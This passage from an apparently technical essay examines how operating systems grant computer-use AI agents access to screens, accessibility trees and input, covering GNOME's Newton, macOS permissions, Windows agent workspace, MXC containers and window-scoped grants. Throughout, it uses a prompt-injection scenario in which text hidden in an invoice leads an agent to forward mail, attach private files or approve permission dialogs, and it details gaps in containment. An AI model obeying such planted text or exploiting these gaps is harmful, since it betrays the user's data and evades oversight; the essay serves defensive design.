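2. The compositor tells the application that somebody wants its tree. The application starts sending updates, each timed to match the picture on the screen.
3. The compositor passes the updates to the assistive program without processing them.
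4. If the assistive program wants to press a button or move the focus, it sends the request back through the compositor.

In Newton, the compositor controls which updates the assistive program receives and which surface has the focus. With AT-SPI, applications send updates directly to assistive programs, and any application can claim to have the focus. Newton also makes it easy to let a screen reader work with sandboxed applications while denying those applications access to other programs' accessibility trees. In the demonstration, the Orca screen reader worked with applications in Flatpak sandboxes that had no access to AT-SPI.

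Because each surface has its own tree and the compositor handles every request, the compositor could in principle let an agent read the expense form but not the chat. The prototype was not built for that, and GNOME describes no check on programs outside a sandbox. An assistive program can discover a surface only when the surface receives keyboard focus or the pointer enters it. This limits snooping but hinders testing tools that need to explore the whole desktop, and it might hinder agents too.

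GTK's *An accessibility update* (2025) reports that the new protocol was still incomplete and unmerged in May 2025. GTK is the toolkit that GNOME applications use to draw their windows. Its developers had separately finished one part of the work, Orca's keyboard shortcuts on Wayland, for GNOME 48. GTK still used AT-SPI by default on Linux. GNOME's *Next-generation accessibility architecture*, an earlier plan for the redesign, says AT-SPI can probably never be dropped completely because some older applications may not suit the new method. As long as a desktop keeps AT-SPI open to every program, an agent can use it to avoid Newton's checks.

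Others have asked for a permission prompt. In 2023, in Fedora's *Are unified Accessibility permissions for Wayland possible?*, a Mac user proposed a single accessibility permission, modelled on Apple's, for all Wayland desktops. The project that received the request is now archived. In a GNOME forum thread, *My Accessibility Stack and the future on Wayland*, one participant suggested turning the private interfaces Orca uses for keyboard shortcuts and pointer tracking into a portal, so that users could control what each assistive program may do. They also said that nobody was available to do the work.

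### Agents that already use the tree

OpenAI's Codex, originally a coding agent, operates Mac apps mainly through the accessibility tree. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* explains that Codex loads a window's contents and structure into the model's input, and falls back on screenshots and clicks at coordinates when necessary. OpenAI built the feature from Sky, a Mac app it had acquired. Codex can work in several apps without bringing them to the front, so it could read a chat in a background window while an employee writes an email.

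Codex needs both the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. OpenAI also requires the user to approve each app separately, and the user can make that approval permanent. It blocks Codex from automating terminals or Codex itself, and from approving security prompts. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, its coding agent Claude Code needs the same two permissions, asks the user to approve apps for each session, and warns that approving a terminal is equivalent to giving the agent shell access.

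These limits are useful, but each company enforces them in its own software. macOS 27.2 records only that the app has the Accessibility permission, and would let it operate a terminal or the chat. If the harness has a bug or an attacker changes it, the app-by-app approvals may fail while the system permission stays in effect. More companies are asking users to trust such software. Google, for example, added computer use to Gemini on the Mac on November 19, 2026, according to *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026).

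### How much the tree helps

TACTILE is an open-source layer that gives existing agents a list of screen elements they can act on. It finds these through the accessibility tree first, then through text recognition on the screen, and relies on the model's vision when neither works. After each action, it checks the interface for evidence of success. Liu and colleagues tested it on tasks from macOSWorld, a benchmark of Mac use, and measured the share that an agent completed within 100 steps.

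Adding TACTILE to Codex raised its success rate from 41.1% to 50.0%. Where the important controls had useful accessibility data, the rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3%. Where they did not, it rose from 27.8% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues also compared four agents on 96 tasks:

| Agent | All tasks, without TACTILE | All tasks, with TACTILE | Accessible apps, without | Accessible apps, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
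| Codex | 38.5% | 50.0% | 46.0% | 59.5% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 43.8% | 39.2% | 51.4% |
| OpenCode | 33.3% | 40.6% | 39.2% | 47.3% |
| Goose | 41.7% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 51.4% |

The four-agent comparison overstates the benefit. For each task, the "with TACTILE" score takes the best of three results, one of which is the result without TACTILE, so it cannot be lower than the baseline. Extra attempts would also tend to raise the score even if TACTILE did nothing. Liu and colleagues call this score an upper bound. They do not describe the first Codex comparison that way, so that comparison is better evidence, though they report no margin of error. The gains are large enough to give developers a reason to ask for access to the accessibility tree, even if their agents can already see the screen.

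### What blind users wanted from an agent

Some people would use an agent as assistive software. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues gave eight blind screen-reader users an agent called OLLA for three weeks. OLLA received screenshots and the accessibility tree, and acted through UI Automation. In their everyday work, the participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications, including Word and Excel.

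With GPT-5 as the model, OLLA completed 52.5% of the commands and made partial progress on another 34%. Four other models, tested later on the same commands, completed between 37.9% and 48.5%. Newer models would probably do better, but the failures show that access to the tree was not enough. In about a quarter of its unsuccessful attempts, GPT-5 invented controls or chose actions that did not match the interface. It also had trouble finding options behind menus, and in one case kept creating new spreadsheet tabs because it did not detect that the task was complete.

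The success rates cover only tasks the participants were willing to delegate. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents. In interviews, participants often asked for help understanding an unfamiliar window or recovering from an error, without handing over the whole task. They also wanted control over consequential actions, and one said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." These answers come from only eight people, but they don't suggest that blind users would want an agent to have unrestricted access just because a screen reader needs it.

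### The argument for a separate permission

The case for separating agents from assistive software has three premises:

1. Agents and assistive software need largely the same powers.
2. Those powers carry different risks in the two kinds of program.
3. A single switch cannot express the difference.

If all three are true, an operating system should have a separate permission for agents, with narrower limits.

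Screen readers and agents need some of the same powers. A screen reader has to find out what is in a window, move between controls and often press them, and Codex uses the same interface to do these things. The Orca screen reader has commands that click, contrary to Jang and colleagues' argument that a screen reader needs only to read. Newton's developers included action requests to support such commands.

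The risks differ mainly because of who chooses the action. If an invoice contains "forward this to accounts", a screen reader reads the sentence aloud and the employee decides what to do, whereas an agent may act on it. The distinction is less clear for voice control, which acts on the speech it picks up. Jang and colleagues found that some voice assistants did not check whether a command came from the user, so an assistive program can also be a confused deputy.

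The accessibility switch in macOS 27.2 gives an agent the same access as a screen reader, while AT-SPI on Linux and UI Automation on Windows give the user no such switch. Apple's 27.3 beta has a separate category for assistive technology. *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (Pandey, 2026) presents the change as a way to control agents.

The premises also support offering narrower permissions to every program. A user could then let a screen magnifier read the screen but not act on it, and let an agent use only two apps. This would avoid having to decide which programs count as agents, but it would also add choices for people who cannot use the computer until their assistive software has full access.

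### The cost to disabled users

Jang and colleagues considered a one-time setup acceptable in exchange for better security. The move to Wayland suggests that the burden on users can be much greater. The user who started the GNOME forum thread could no longer use GNOME after it removed X11 support, and wrote part of a reply with gaze-ocr, a tool that needs to observe the screen. Other participants answered that Orca already worked and that developers were improving the rest, which does not help someone whose own tool has stopped working. *Wayland accessibility concerns from a disabled user*, a 2025 mailing-list post, raises the same worry about software that must monitor and inject input across applications.

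A special category for assistive technology would protect these users only if their tools qualified. Large screen-reader companies can apply for an entitlement and sign their software, but a disabled programmer who combines several scripts may not be able to. Many programs also don't fit clearly as either assistive technology or AI agents. The person who filed the Fedora request used Apple's permission for voice control, text expansion and window management, none of which requires an AI agent.

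Consent prompts can also exclude people. Jang and colleagues proposed prompts designed for different disabilities. For example, the system could read the question aloud to a blind user and accept F or J as the answer, since those keys have marks the user can feel.

OLLA is the hardest case to classify. If an operating system treated it as assistive technology, it could have access to every application, and hidden instructions in a document could still influence its actions. If the system treated it as an ordinary agent, a blind user might have to approve applications one by one to get help that a sighted user wouldn't need. Participants wanted to be asked before an important click, and neither category would provide that, because the permissions record which programs an app may control but not which of its clicks would be hard to undo.

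## Containing the agent in its own session or a restricted process

An operating system can avoid many of these permission problems by keeping the agent off the user's desktop. On Windows, the agent can have its own user account and session. Windows creates a session when someone signs in, and each session has its own desktop, clipboard and input. The agent's screenshots then show only the windows in its session, and its clicks and keystrokes go only to those windows. The user keeps working in another session.

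Families already use sessions this way when two people stay signed in to one PC and take turns. Neither person's ordinary programs can read or click the other's windows.

The separate account matters as much as the separate screen. A harness on a virtual X11 display cannot read the windows on the real one, but if it runs under the employee's account, it can still open the employee's files and use any access keys stored in them. An agent with its own account starts without access to those files or keys.

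### Agent workspace

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes agent workspace, a Windows feature that gives each agent its own account and a contained place to work. In the first preview, that place is a separate Windows session. In November 2025, Microsoft began gradually releasing the feature to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows. Copilot Actions, a Microsoft agent that clicks, types and scrolls in apps, runs in the workspace.

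The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this turns it on for everyone who uses the computer.

An agent's account has limited access to the user's profile, the folder where Windows keeps a person's files and settings. The main exceptions are Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the feature let agents read and change files in all six. A later preview build asks the user first and has a settings page for each agent, with the options "Allow always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow". The chosen option applies to all six folders, so an agent that needs one invoice from Downloads may also get access to everything in Documents.

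Agents can also use any app installed for all users and any folder open to every account. To keep an app away from agents, an administrator has to install it only for particular users. The agent's isolation is therefore only as strict as the computer's existing rules for other users, which the owner of a single-user PC may never have considered.

Microsoft's stated principles are stricter than this preview. They require an agent's privileges to be "granular, specific and time bound" and never to exceed those of the user who started it. Users should be able to review an agent's plan and watch the agent carry it out, and Windows should be able to check the agent's activity against a log that shows any tampering. Microsoft also wants users to approve every request for their data and every action, which is hard to reconcile with permanent permission to change files in six folders.

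Agent workspace was still an experimental preview when Microsoft updated its description in December 2025. In 2026, Microsoft built a similar combination of account and session into a developer toolkit.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) lets a developer write a policy listing what a program may use, such as files and network destinations, and run the program in a container that enforces the policy. Microsoft announced an early preview in June 2026, in *Windows platform security for AI agents*, and made MXC generally available on October 7. Version 1.0 of the software kit came out the same day for Rust, .NET and Node.js, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026).

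Security researcher Tyler Holmwood read the source code that Microsoft published in June and found that MXC itself does fairly little (*MXC Internals*, 2026). It reads the policy, chooses a container, translates the policy into that container's own controls and runs the program. The June code listed ten kinds of container for Windows, Linux and macOS, from restricted processes to full virtual machines, though one was only a placeholder.

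Process isolation keeps the program in the user's session but restricts what its process can do. On Windows, it normally uses an AppContainer, which starts with almost no access and gains only what the policy grants. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it starts quickly. GitHub Copilot CLI, a terminal coding agent, uses it to restrict the code that its model generates.

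Session isolation goes further and runs the program under another account. Holmwood traced the steps:

1. MXC asks Windows to create an account for the agent.
2. It shares the folders that the developer has requested with that account.
3. Windows starts a session, and the program runs in it.
4. When the work is finished, MXC stops the session and removes the account.

By default, Windows denies the new account access to the user's profile, personal settings and protected secrets, as it would for another person's account. The agent can access only the folders that someone shares with it and whatever the computer makes available to accounts of its type. Holmwood could not determine how much that included, because the Windows component that creates the account had not been released.

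The Windows function for sharing a folder also shares everything beneath it, so a request for a whole drive would expose nearly all of its contents. MXC's developers added a filter that drops requests for whole drives and certain system folders. A comment in the code calls the filter an emergency mitigation, and the developers intended to remove it once Windows offered a narrower way to share.

### Windows, clipboard and input

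MXC's policy also covers the graphical interface. The defaults below come from demondelap1ace's *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* (2026), a set of notes on the June preview. The description of how they are enforced comes from Holmwood's reading of the code for AppContainers.

| Setting | Default | What Windows does to enforce the default |
|---|---|---|
| Visible windows | None allowed | Blocks the process's calls to win32k, the part of the Windows kernel that handles windows and input |
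| Clipboard | No access | Applies one job limit on reading and another on writing |
| Input injection | Not allowed | Applies a job limit, but only on newer builds of Windows |

The policy file only describes what the developer intends and blocks nothing by itself, as demondelap1ace points out. On Windows, most of the enforcement comes from jobs, which are groups of processes that Windows manages together. A job's limits apply to every process in it. MXC creates the program's process in a suspended state, adds it to a job and then lets it run, so the limits are in place before its first instruction.

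Another job limit stops a process from using window handles that belong to processes outside its job, according to Microsoft's *JOBOBJECT_BASIC_UI_RESTRICTIONS structure (winnt.h)*. A program needs a window's handle to send it messages, so the limit protects windows outside the container from the messages used in shatter attacks. MXC's developers wrote a test program that attempts the forbidden operations from inside a container and checks that they fail.

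MXC leaves out the job limit on input injection on older builds of Windows, which don't support it and would reject the whole request if it were included. This hardly matters while the policy forbids windows, because injected input also has to go through win32k. But if a developer allows windows and forbids injection, older builds have no job limit to block the injection. UIPI should still protect the user's ordinary windows, since AppContainers normally run at low integrity.

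These defaults suit code that doesn't need a screen. A computer-use agent would lose the windows and input injection it needs. A single switch also controls all injection, so a developer cannot allow typing into the expense form alone. The preview had no separate setting for screen capture.

A developer can avoid the problem by containing only part of an agent. Microsoft says MXC can hold the code a model writes, a plugin, a tool, the harness or the entire agent. If the developer contains only the generated code, the harness can still capture the display and click like any other program at medium integrity. The developer could then truthfully say that the agent uses MXC, even though nothing limits the agent's access to the user's screen.

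### From the June preview to general availability

In June, Microsoft warned on MXC's code repository that some generated policies were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". A security boundary is a separation that Microsoft commits to defending, so it treats a way through one as a vulnerability. Session isolation was also experimental and required a test build of Windows.

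Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first. These sessions normally have no desktop that a person can see or use. That is enough for an agent that runs commands in the background, but an agent that uses application windows needs a desktop to open them in.

By October, Microsoft was making stronger claims. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) states that an agent "cannot be its own security authority" and that something independent of the agent must enforce its limits. In its example, a coding agent has to update a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but it may not change that configuration. The container is meant to block any such change, even if the agent decides it is the quickest way to finish. The policy stays outside the container so that the agent cannot give itself more access, which follows Anderson's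 requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof.

However, the example concerns files, and general availability does not mean that every container is a security boundary or that an isolated session now has a desktop. Anyone building a computer-use agent on MXC would need to check both points for the container they chose.

Some of the management tools were also unfinished. Microsoft said in October that its identity service, Entra, would soon help distinguish an agent's activity from the user's. Policies for managing process containers through Intune, the company's device-management service, were due "soon", according to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026).

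### A desktop in the cloud

Windows 365 for Agents, which was generally available by June 2026, puts the agent on a different computer. This is a Cloud PC, a Windows desktop in Microsoft's data centers that the organization manages through Intune. If an attacker takes over the agent, the organization can discard that desktop.

The main benefit of a Cloud PC is a stronger boundary, because an agent that broke out of its session would not be on the same machine as the employee's files, as it would be on the employee's own PC. Microsoft says developers can move an agent between the two without rewriting its logic. However, the employee's open windows are also on a different machine from the agent, and somebody has to send it every file it needs.

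### Should a computer treat an agent as a user?

Giving an agent its own account means treating it as another user of the computer. Because of a bug in Windows' agent workspace, someone who tried to shut down the PC while Copilot Actions was busy could see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

Desktop systems protect one user's files and windows from other users much more firmly than they protect a user's programs from each other. The weaker protection made sense as long as programs did what their user had chosen them to do, but text in a stranger's invoice can change what an agent does. This is the argument for putting the agent behind the boundary that already separates users.

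Giving the agent its own account also helps with responsibility, because the computer then records the agent's actions under the agent's name instead of the employee's. OpenAI similarly advises businesses to distinguish the agent from the person or organization responsible for it.

Another reason to contain the agent is that people get tired of answering permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and that people pay less attention to each one as the number grows. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show that the approvals were mistakes. But a session boundary still restricts the agent when the user has stopped reading the prompts.

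An agent with its own account differs most from a human user in the work it does. A colleague has a mailbox, a login for the expense system and a job, and can be held responsible for misusing them, whereas an agent's account starts empty and everything the agent does in it is someone else's work. The user therefore has to keep passing files and logins into the account, and each one restores some of the authority that the separate account removed.

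Under Microsoft's own principles, an agent may never have more rights than the user who started it, and only that user, not even the computer's administrator, should have special access to it. Ordinary accounts follow neither rule, so the comparison is inexact here too. An agent account is more like a subordinate of one particular user, and Windows has rarely had accounts of that kind.

### Tasks that need the user's own desktop

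A separate session suits jobs such as renaming receipts in Downloads or comparing prices on public websites, which need only shared files or a browser. The user can do something else meanwhile without competing with the agent for the pointer.

Questions about an open window, such as what an error message means, are harder for an agent in another session because it cannot see the employee's window. The employee could save a screenshot to a shared folder, but would have to do so again whenever the window changed. A separate session would also have prevented OLLA from giving its blind users the help they often wanted with unfamiliar windows.

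The agent also can't reach unsaved work, such as a half-written report that may exist only in the memory of a program in the user's session. If the agent opens the last saved copy, it works on an old version, and someone has to merge the two later. The user can save the report and leave it alone until the agent finishes, but then loses the advantage of working at the same time.

Logins are the most common difficulty. A browser keeps them in the user's profile, outside the six shared folders, so the agent's browser starts signed out. If the user signs in there, the agent can do anything on that website that the user can, despite running in a separate Windows account. Where the service supports it, a better solution is to give the agent its own login with limited permissions. For example, an employer could let the agent draft expense claims but not submit them. Personal webmail may not offer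 this option.

Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes an arrangement in which the agent stays in the user's session. Windows can tag the processes that the agent starts, run its tool calls in containers and filter its access to files and the network, and the user can still confirm sensitive actions. This arrangement suits a programmer who wants to keep existing tools and logins, but none of these controls limits which of the user's windows a computer-use agent can see.

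Moving OpenAI's Codex to a separate session on the Mac would protect the user's other windows, but Codex would lose access to the logged-in apps and current documents that make it useful.

### The expense form in a separate session

Suppose the employee saves the invoice in Downloads, allows the agent to use the six folders, and signs in to the expense system in the agent's browser. The private chat and the password manager stay open in the employee's session, where the agent cannot capture them in screenshots or click on them.

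A new chat message can still take the keyboard focus, but only on the employee's desktop, so the agent's keystrokes go to the expense form in the other session. If a program on the employee's desktop requests access to files, the agent cannot click "Allow" there. The separate session therefore prevents three of the original four failures, at least for the employee's own windows.

The session does not stop the agent from obeying the instruction that somebody added to the invoice. The agent cannot open the password manager, but it can use the expense system as the employee and read and change the files in six folders. It might attach a private document to the claim, or upload one to a website if its network access allows it. An MXC network policy could block the upload, but it would have to permit the expense system, so the agent could still attach the private document to the claim.

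The older problems also return inside the agent's session as more applications are opened there. If the invoice arrived by email, the employee might sign in to the mailbox in the agent's browser to save a step. The mailbox and the expense form are then on the same desktop, so the agent can read both and can forward an email when it is supposed to be filling in the form. The session boundary cannot separate the two, because the employee has put both inside the agent's session. A pop-up can also take the focus from the form, and the agent can answer dialogs that appear in front of the form.

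## Limiting an agent to particular windows

To keep an agent in the expense form while a mailbox is open in the same session, an employee needs a permission that covers the form but not the mailbox. Current systems offer several permissions that seem to do this, but most restrict only what the agent can see, not where it can type.

### What a window grant has to cover

A permission is scoped to windows if it meets two conditions:

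1. It lists the windows the agent may use, either individually or as all the windows of a named app.
2. The same list governs screen capture, the accessibility tree and input injection.

The second condition is harder to meet, because an agent whose screenshots show only the form may still be able to type into the chat or read it through the accessibility tree.

A grant for an app is looser than a grant for a window, because the app may open more windows later. Grants for a display or a session are looser still.

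| Grant | What it covers | What else the agent may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Everything in one login session | The mailbox next to the form |
| Display | Everything on one monitor | Notifications, and any window the user drags there |
| App | All of an app's windows, now and later | Other documents open in the same app |
| Window | The listed windows only | Depends on the rules for menus, dialogs and the clipboard |

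In macOS, the Accessibility switch is set separately for each controlling app, but it doesn't limit which other apps that app can control. The Automation permission also specifies the app to be controlled.

### Window capture with desktop-wide input

Linux portals let a user share a single window. To move the pointer to an exact position or simulate a touch, a program has to name the video stream that the position belongs to. According to Flatpak's documentation, calls for key presses, scrolling and relative pointer movement ("40 pixels to the right") don't include a stream. The user can allow or refuse keyboard input as a whole, but can't limit it to the shared window.

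macOS and Windows have the same imbalance. Each has a picker for sharing one window, but neither ties input to the window the user picked. macOS even warns users when an app wants more than the picker would give it. The alert, which a developer quotes in *help with "App is Requesting to Bypass System Private Window Picker" alert*, says that the app "is requesting to bypass the system private window picker". It concerns recording the screen and sound, and the app's ability to click and type is a separate matter.

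### Following one click

Suppose the top left corner of the expense form is at (400, 200) on the desktop. In a picture of that window alone, the agent finds the amount field at (120, 80), which means 120 pixels from the left edge and 80 from the top. To find the field on the desktop, the system adds the two positions:

(400 + 120, 200 + 80) = (520, 280)

GNOME's compositor, Mutter, does this addition itself and moves a virtual pointer to the resulting position. Until Ådahl fixed it in January 2018, Mutter skipped the addition, so a click went to the wrong place whenever a stream did not start at the desktop's corner. Later that year, Fourdan (2018), in *screen-cast*, added an interface for translating positions within a single window.

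The desktop can change in the seconds between the agent's screenshot and its click.

| What happened in the meantime | Where the field is now | Where a click at (520, 280) lands |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (520, 280) | In the amount field |
| The form moved 300 pixels to the right | (820, 280) | 180 pixels left of the form, on whatever is there |
| A chat window opened over the form, with its corner at (500, 250) | (520, 280), under the chat | In the chat |

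An agent can give input coordinates relative to a window and let the compositor add the window's position on the screen. This helps if the window has moved, because the compositor can use its current position when the event arrives. Wayland programs generally have to rely on the compositor for this, because they don't know where windows are.

Current coordinates do not help when the chat window covers the form. The addition gives the correct point on the desktop, but the chat is on top there and receives the input. The agent may have no way of noticing. *Take ScreenCaptureKit to the next level*, by Apple engineers Yang and Mills (2022), explains that a single-window capture on macOS always includes the window's full content, even if other windows cover it or it is off the screen, so the agent would see an unobstructed form. A screenshot of the whole display would have shown the chat, so limiting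 the capture without limiting the input removes a warning the agent used to have. Input properly limited to the form would either reach the form or fail.

Scaling is another source of error. macOS shrinks a captured window if it is too large for the video frame, and reports the scale factor with the picture. In Yang and Mills's example, the factor is 0.77, so the amount field appears at about (92, 62). A harness that did not divide by 0.77 would click at (492, 262), 28 pixels too far left and 18 too high. Harnesses also shrink pictures. In Anthropic's example, Claude Code reduces a screenshot on a 16-inch MacBook Pro from 3456×2234 pixels to roughly 1372×887, so one pixel in the model's picture covers about 2.5 screen pixels in each direction.

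### Matching a picture to an input region

On Linux, the portal's video and libei's input travel over separate connections, so a program needs to know which input region corresponds to which video stream. The portal can report a stream's position on the desktop if the stream shows a monitor, but not if it shows a window. According to Flatpak's documentation, the compositor can instead attach the same optional label, a `mapping_id`, to both a video stream and an input region.

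A region is a rectangle in which a virtual device may send events. *ei_device*, a page of the libei protocol documentation, states that regions need not cover the whole desktop and that a program may send input only for points inside them. A compositor could therefore give the agent a pointer that works only inside the expense form's rectangle.

GNOME partly supports limiting an agent to particular windows. According to GNOME's *Multi EIS in remote desktop and PW stream integration*, libei devices used to cover every monitor, regardless of what the user had shared. The change made libei usable with streams of single windows and selected areas. Devices still cover whole monitors in sessions without a video stream, so a program that requests only input can get a pointer with a wider range than one that also requests to see a window. KDE gives each portal request its own input connection, but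 it does this to enforce the device types the user approved.

The interfaces leave much to the compositor. The label is optional, and libei does not guarantee that it is unique. Regions stay fixed for as long as the virtual device exists, so a resized window needs a new device, and the old and new regions may briefly share a label during the resize. The libei documentation also says that regions should not overlap and does not define what happens if they do. Desktop windows often overlap, but a compositor can keep their regions separate because regions use a private coordinate system that need not match the real desktop.

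None of this limits the keyboard, because a key press has no position. To limit typing to particular windows, the compositor would have to check which window has focus before passing on each key press, or pause the agent's keyboard whenever an unlisted window gained focus. libei doesn't require it to do either.

### Menus, dialogs and other awkward cases

A window grant also needs rules for things that do not fit neatly inside one window.

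Menus and child dialogs are the most common complication. If the expense form has a drop-down list of cost centers, the system may treat the list as a separate window. Yang and Mills say that a single-window capture leaves out pop-up and child windows, so the agent could open the list and see no change. Capturing by app includes them automatically. macOS 14.2 changed the defaults, so *mac-capture* (PatTheMav, 2024) had to make the recording program OBS Studio request child windows and the menu bar explicitly. A grant should cover any menus and dialogs that the listed window opens. On Wayland, drawing a rectangle around the form isn't enough, because a menu can extend past its edge. While a menu is open, the program that owns it receives pointer events for all its windows, according to a protocol rule quoted in Red Hat's issue tracker. The compositor would need to check which of those windows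 the agent may click.

That rule becomes risky with a file picker. When the employee clicks "Attach receipt", a dialog opens that can browse every folder the employee can. On macOS, a separate system process draws the dialog, so a grant that covers only the expense program's own windows would leave it out, and the agent couldn't attach anything. If the grant includes the picker, the agent can look through the employee's files and attach the wrong one. It is safer for the employee to choose the receipt, though this interrupts the agent.

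Notifications are easier to handle. They don't belong to any permitted window, so the agent should not be able to see or click on them. A capture that starts from a list of permitted windows leaves them out, but a capture of the whole display includes them unless the capturing program chooses to exclude them. Yang and Mills show how to do this for Notification Center.

If the agent drags the invoice from a file window onto the form, both windows have to be on the list, and dropping the file passes data from the first window to the second window's program. Permission to use both windows doesn't necessarily include permission to move data between them. An employee may be happy for an agent to read a customer database and to write in a public forum, but not to drag a row from one to the other.

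The clipboard has the same problem, and it belongs to no window. A portal session treats clipboard access as one optional permission for the whole session, and Claude Code's approval prompt lists it separately from the apps. Withholding that access may not be enough, because an agent that can paste into a field it can see can read a password the employee has just copied. A complete window grant would have to account for where copied text came from, or at least keep the agent's clipboard separate from the user's.

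ScreenCaptureKit always captures audio for a whole app, even when the agent is limited to one window, so an agent that receives sound from one Safari window also receives it from the others.

A browser window can have a bank, a chat and an expense form open in different tabs, but the operating system may detect only one window, so the browser has to make the finer distinctions. *Viewport Capture* (Alon, Bruaroey and Petersson, 2024), a draft for the web standards body W3C, defines a way to use only the browser's viewport, the area that shows the page, as a video source. The built-in browser pane in Claude's desktop app asks for approval for each site, and Anthropic's *Desktop application* says that even subdomains need separate approval. Neither approach separates a trustworthy part of a page from a comment posted by a stranger.

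### Claude's controls

A user's approval for Claude to use an app normally lasts one session. In a coding session started from Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone, approval expires after 30 minutes.

The kind of app then determines how much Claude may do, and users can't change these tiers.

| Tier | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Browsers and trading platforms | Claude can read an expense form on a web page but can't fill it in |
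| Click only | Terminals and code editors | Claude can click and scroll but can't type a command |
| Full control | Everything else | Claude can fill in a form in a desktop expense program |

The tiers push Claude towards more specialized tools, such as its browser extension for web pages. Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Users can block other apps.

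A Linux portal can also grant control of the pointer without the keyboard, but only for a whole session, whereas Claude's click-only tier applies to particular apps. Anthropic's software limits what Claude sees by hiding other windows while Claude works. In the command-line version, the approval prompt shows how many apps the software will hide, and Claude's screenshots leave out the terminal where Claude is running.

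Hiding windows makes it awkward for the user and the agent to share the computer. On macOS 15 or later, Claude in Cowork now works in background windows by default. It leaves the user's pointer and keyboard alone, generally waits while the user is typing, and asks before taking over the full screen for the first time in a session. A setting called "Full control" restores the old arrangement. It has the same name as the third tier, but it controls whether Claude takes over the screen.

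Running the agent in the background should make it less likely that an incoming chat message diverts its keystrokes, because the agent no longer relies on the user's keyboard focus. The effect on privacy is less clear. Anthropic still warns that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in approved apps, and advises users to close sensitive apps first. An employee who wants to keep chatting while Claude fills in the form can't close the chat app.

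### Codex and OpenClaw

In OpenAI's Codex, an app on the "Always allow" list stays approved until the user removes it. On a Mac, Codex has its own cursor, and several agents can work in parallel without disturbing the user, according to OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything*. On Windows, Codex takes over the user's cursor, according to *Codex Computer Use and the In-App Browser in Practice* (2026). OpenAI tells users to cancel a task if Codex starts interacting with the wrong window.

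Users can let Codex work after the Mac has locked. Codex then briefly unlocks the Mac for an active task and covers every display. The authorization applies only to that unlock attempt.

OpenClaw, an agent system that can control a paired Mac, limits control by time. Its owner or administrator "arms" the command that operates the pointer and keyboard for a set period, such as 30 minutes. During that period, the command applies to the whole desktop, and OpenClaw doesn't ask for confirmation of individual actions. The authorization can also be permanent.

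A time limit helps protect against forgotten permissions. If the employee gives the agent control on Monday and forgets about it, the agent will no longer have control when a malicious invoice arrives on Thursday. But the limit offers little protection during the 30 minutes, since an agent can send an email in seconds. The employee therefore has reason to also want a window grant, which limits which programs an attack can reach.

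OpenClaw also requires each click to include the identifier of a particular screenshot, and rejects the click if that identifier belongs to another display or the display's layout has changed. This prevents a click meant for one monitor from landing on another. It does not detect a chat window that has opened over the form on the same monitor, and OpenClaw advises taking a new screenshot whenever the scene may have changed. Typing is easier to interrupt, because OpenClaw sends text one character at a time and stops before the next character if the user pauses or disables control.

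### When the agent's own software enforces the limit

An app list enforced by the harness applies regardless of what the model has read. Anthropic tells users not to rely on Claude's training as a substitute for blocking sensitive apps.

However, the operating system gives the harness access to the whole desktop, so the employee has to trust the company's code and can't see the list in the system's settings. Someone who uses both Claude and Codex also has to block the chat separately in each.

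System enforcement would fix those problems, but an agent could still act outside its approved windows through an approved program. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an approved email app that opens in Chrome, which the user has not approved. Its software can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. An operating system that enforced window grants perfectly would face the same difficulty, because the email app opens the link and has permission to do so. In security terms, the email app is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of an agent that lacks them.

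### Apps that hide their own windows

A program can also hide its own windows from screen captures. On macOS, it does this by setting a window's sharing mode (Apple's *CGWindowSharingType*) to "none". On Windows, as Orlov explains on Product Hunt, the older of two settings leaves a black rectangle in the capture, and the newer one removes the window entirely.

Omitting a window from a screenshot can be worse for an agent than blacking it out, because a black rectangle at least shows that something is there. If a password manager hidden from capture covers part of the expense form, the screenshot may show the form as though nothing were in front of it. When the agent clicks on the amount field, the click lands on the password manager.

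The macOS version has also become unreliable. A developer reported in *On macOS 15.4+, NSWindow with kCGWindowSharingStateSharingNone still captured by ScreenCaptureKit* (2025) that a marked window still appeared in captures. Another found, in *ScreenCaptureKit sample initially omits application with NSWindowSharingType NSWindowSharingNone*, that Apple's sample program left out a marked app at first but showed it after the user toggled an unrelated option. Apple's QuickTime captured the app immediately. An Apple engineer asked for a bug report, so it isn't clear which behavior Apple intends. An older thread, *Why is NSWindow's sharingType not being honoured when in fullscreen mode*, describes the protection failing in full-screen mode, and someone replied that the problem remained seven years later.

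Where hiding works, it can also affect people the developer didn't mean to block. The developer in *Technical guidance request* wanted to prevent recording, but users who mirrored their screens over AirPlay, Apple's wireless display system, also got a gray or blank area. An app that hid itself from agents this way would also disappear from a video meeting where the user wanted to show it.

Only an app's developer can choose to hide its windows from screen capture. A writer for iotools.cloud tried to build a Mac utility that would let users hide any app, such as Notes, and found that one app cannot hide another's windows. If an employee's chat program doesn't hide its own windows, the employee can't use this setting to keep them out of an agent's screenshots.

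## Telling the user's input from the agent's

Limiting an agent to the expense form achieves little if the agent can click "Allow" on a request for access to more windows. To prevent this, the user and the system need a trusted path between them. The employee must be able to tell a real system dialog from a program's imitation, and the system must be able to verify that the employee, not a program, clicked "Allow".

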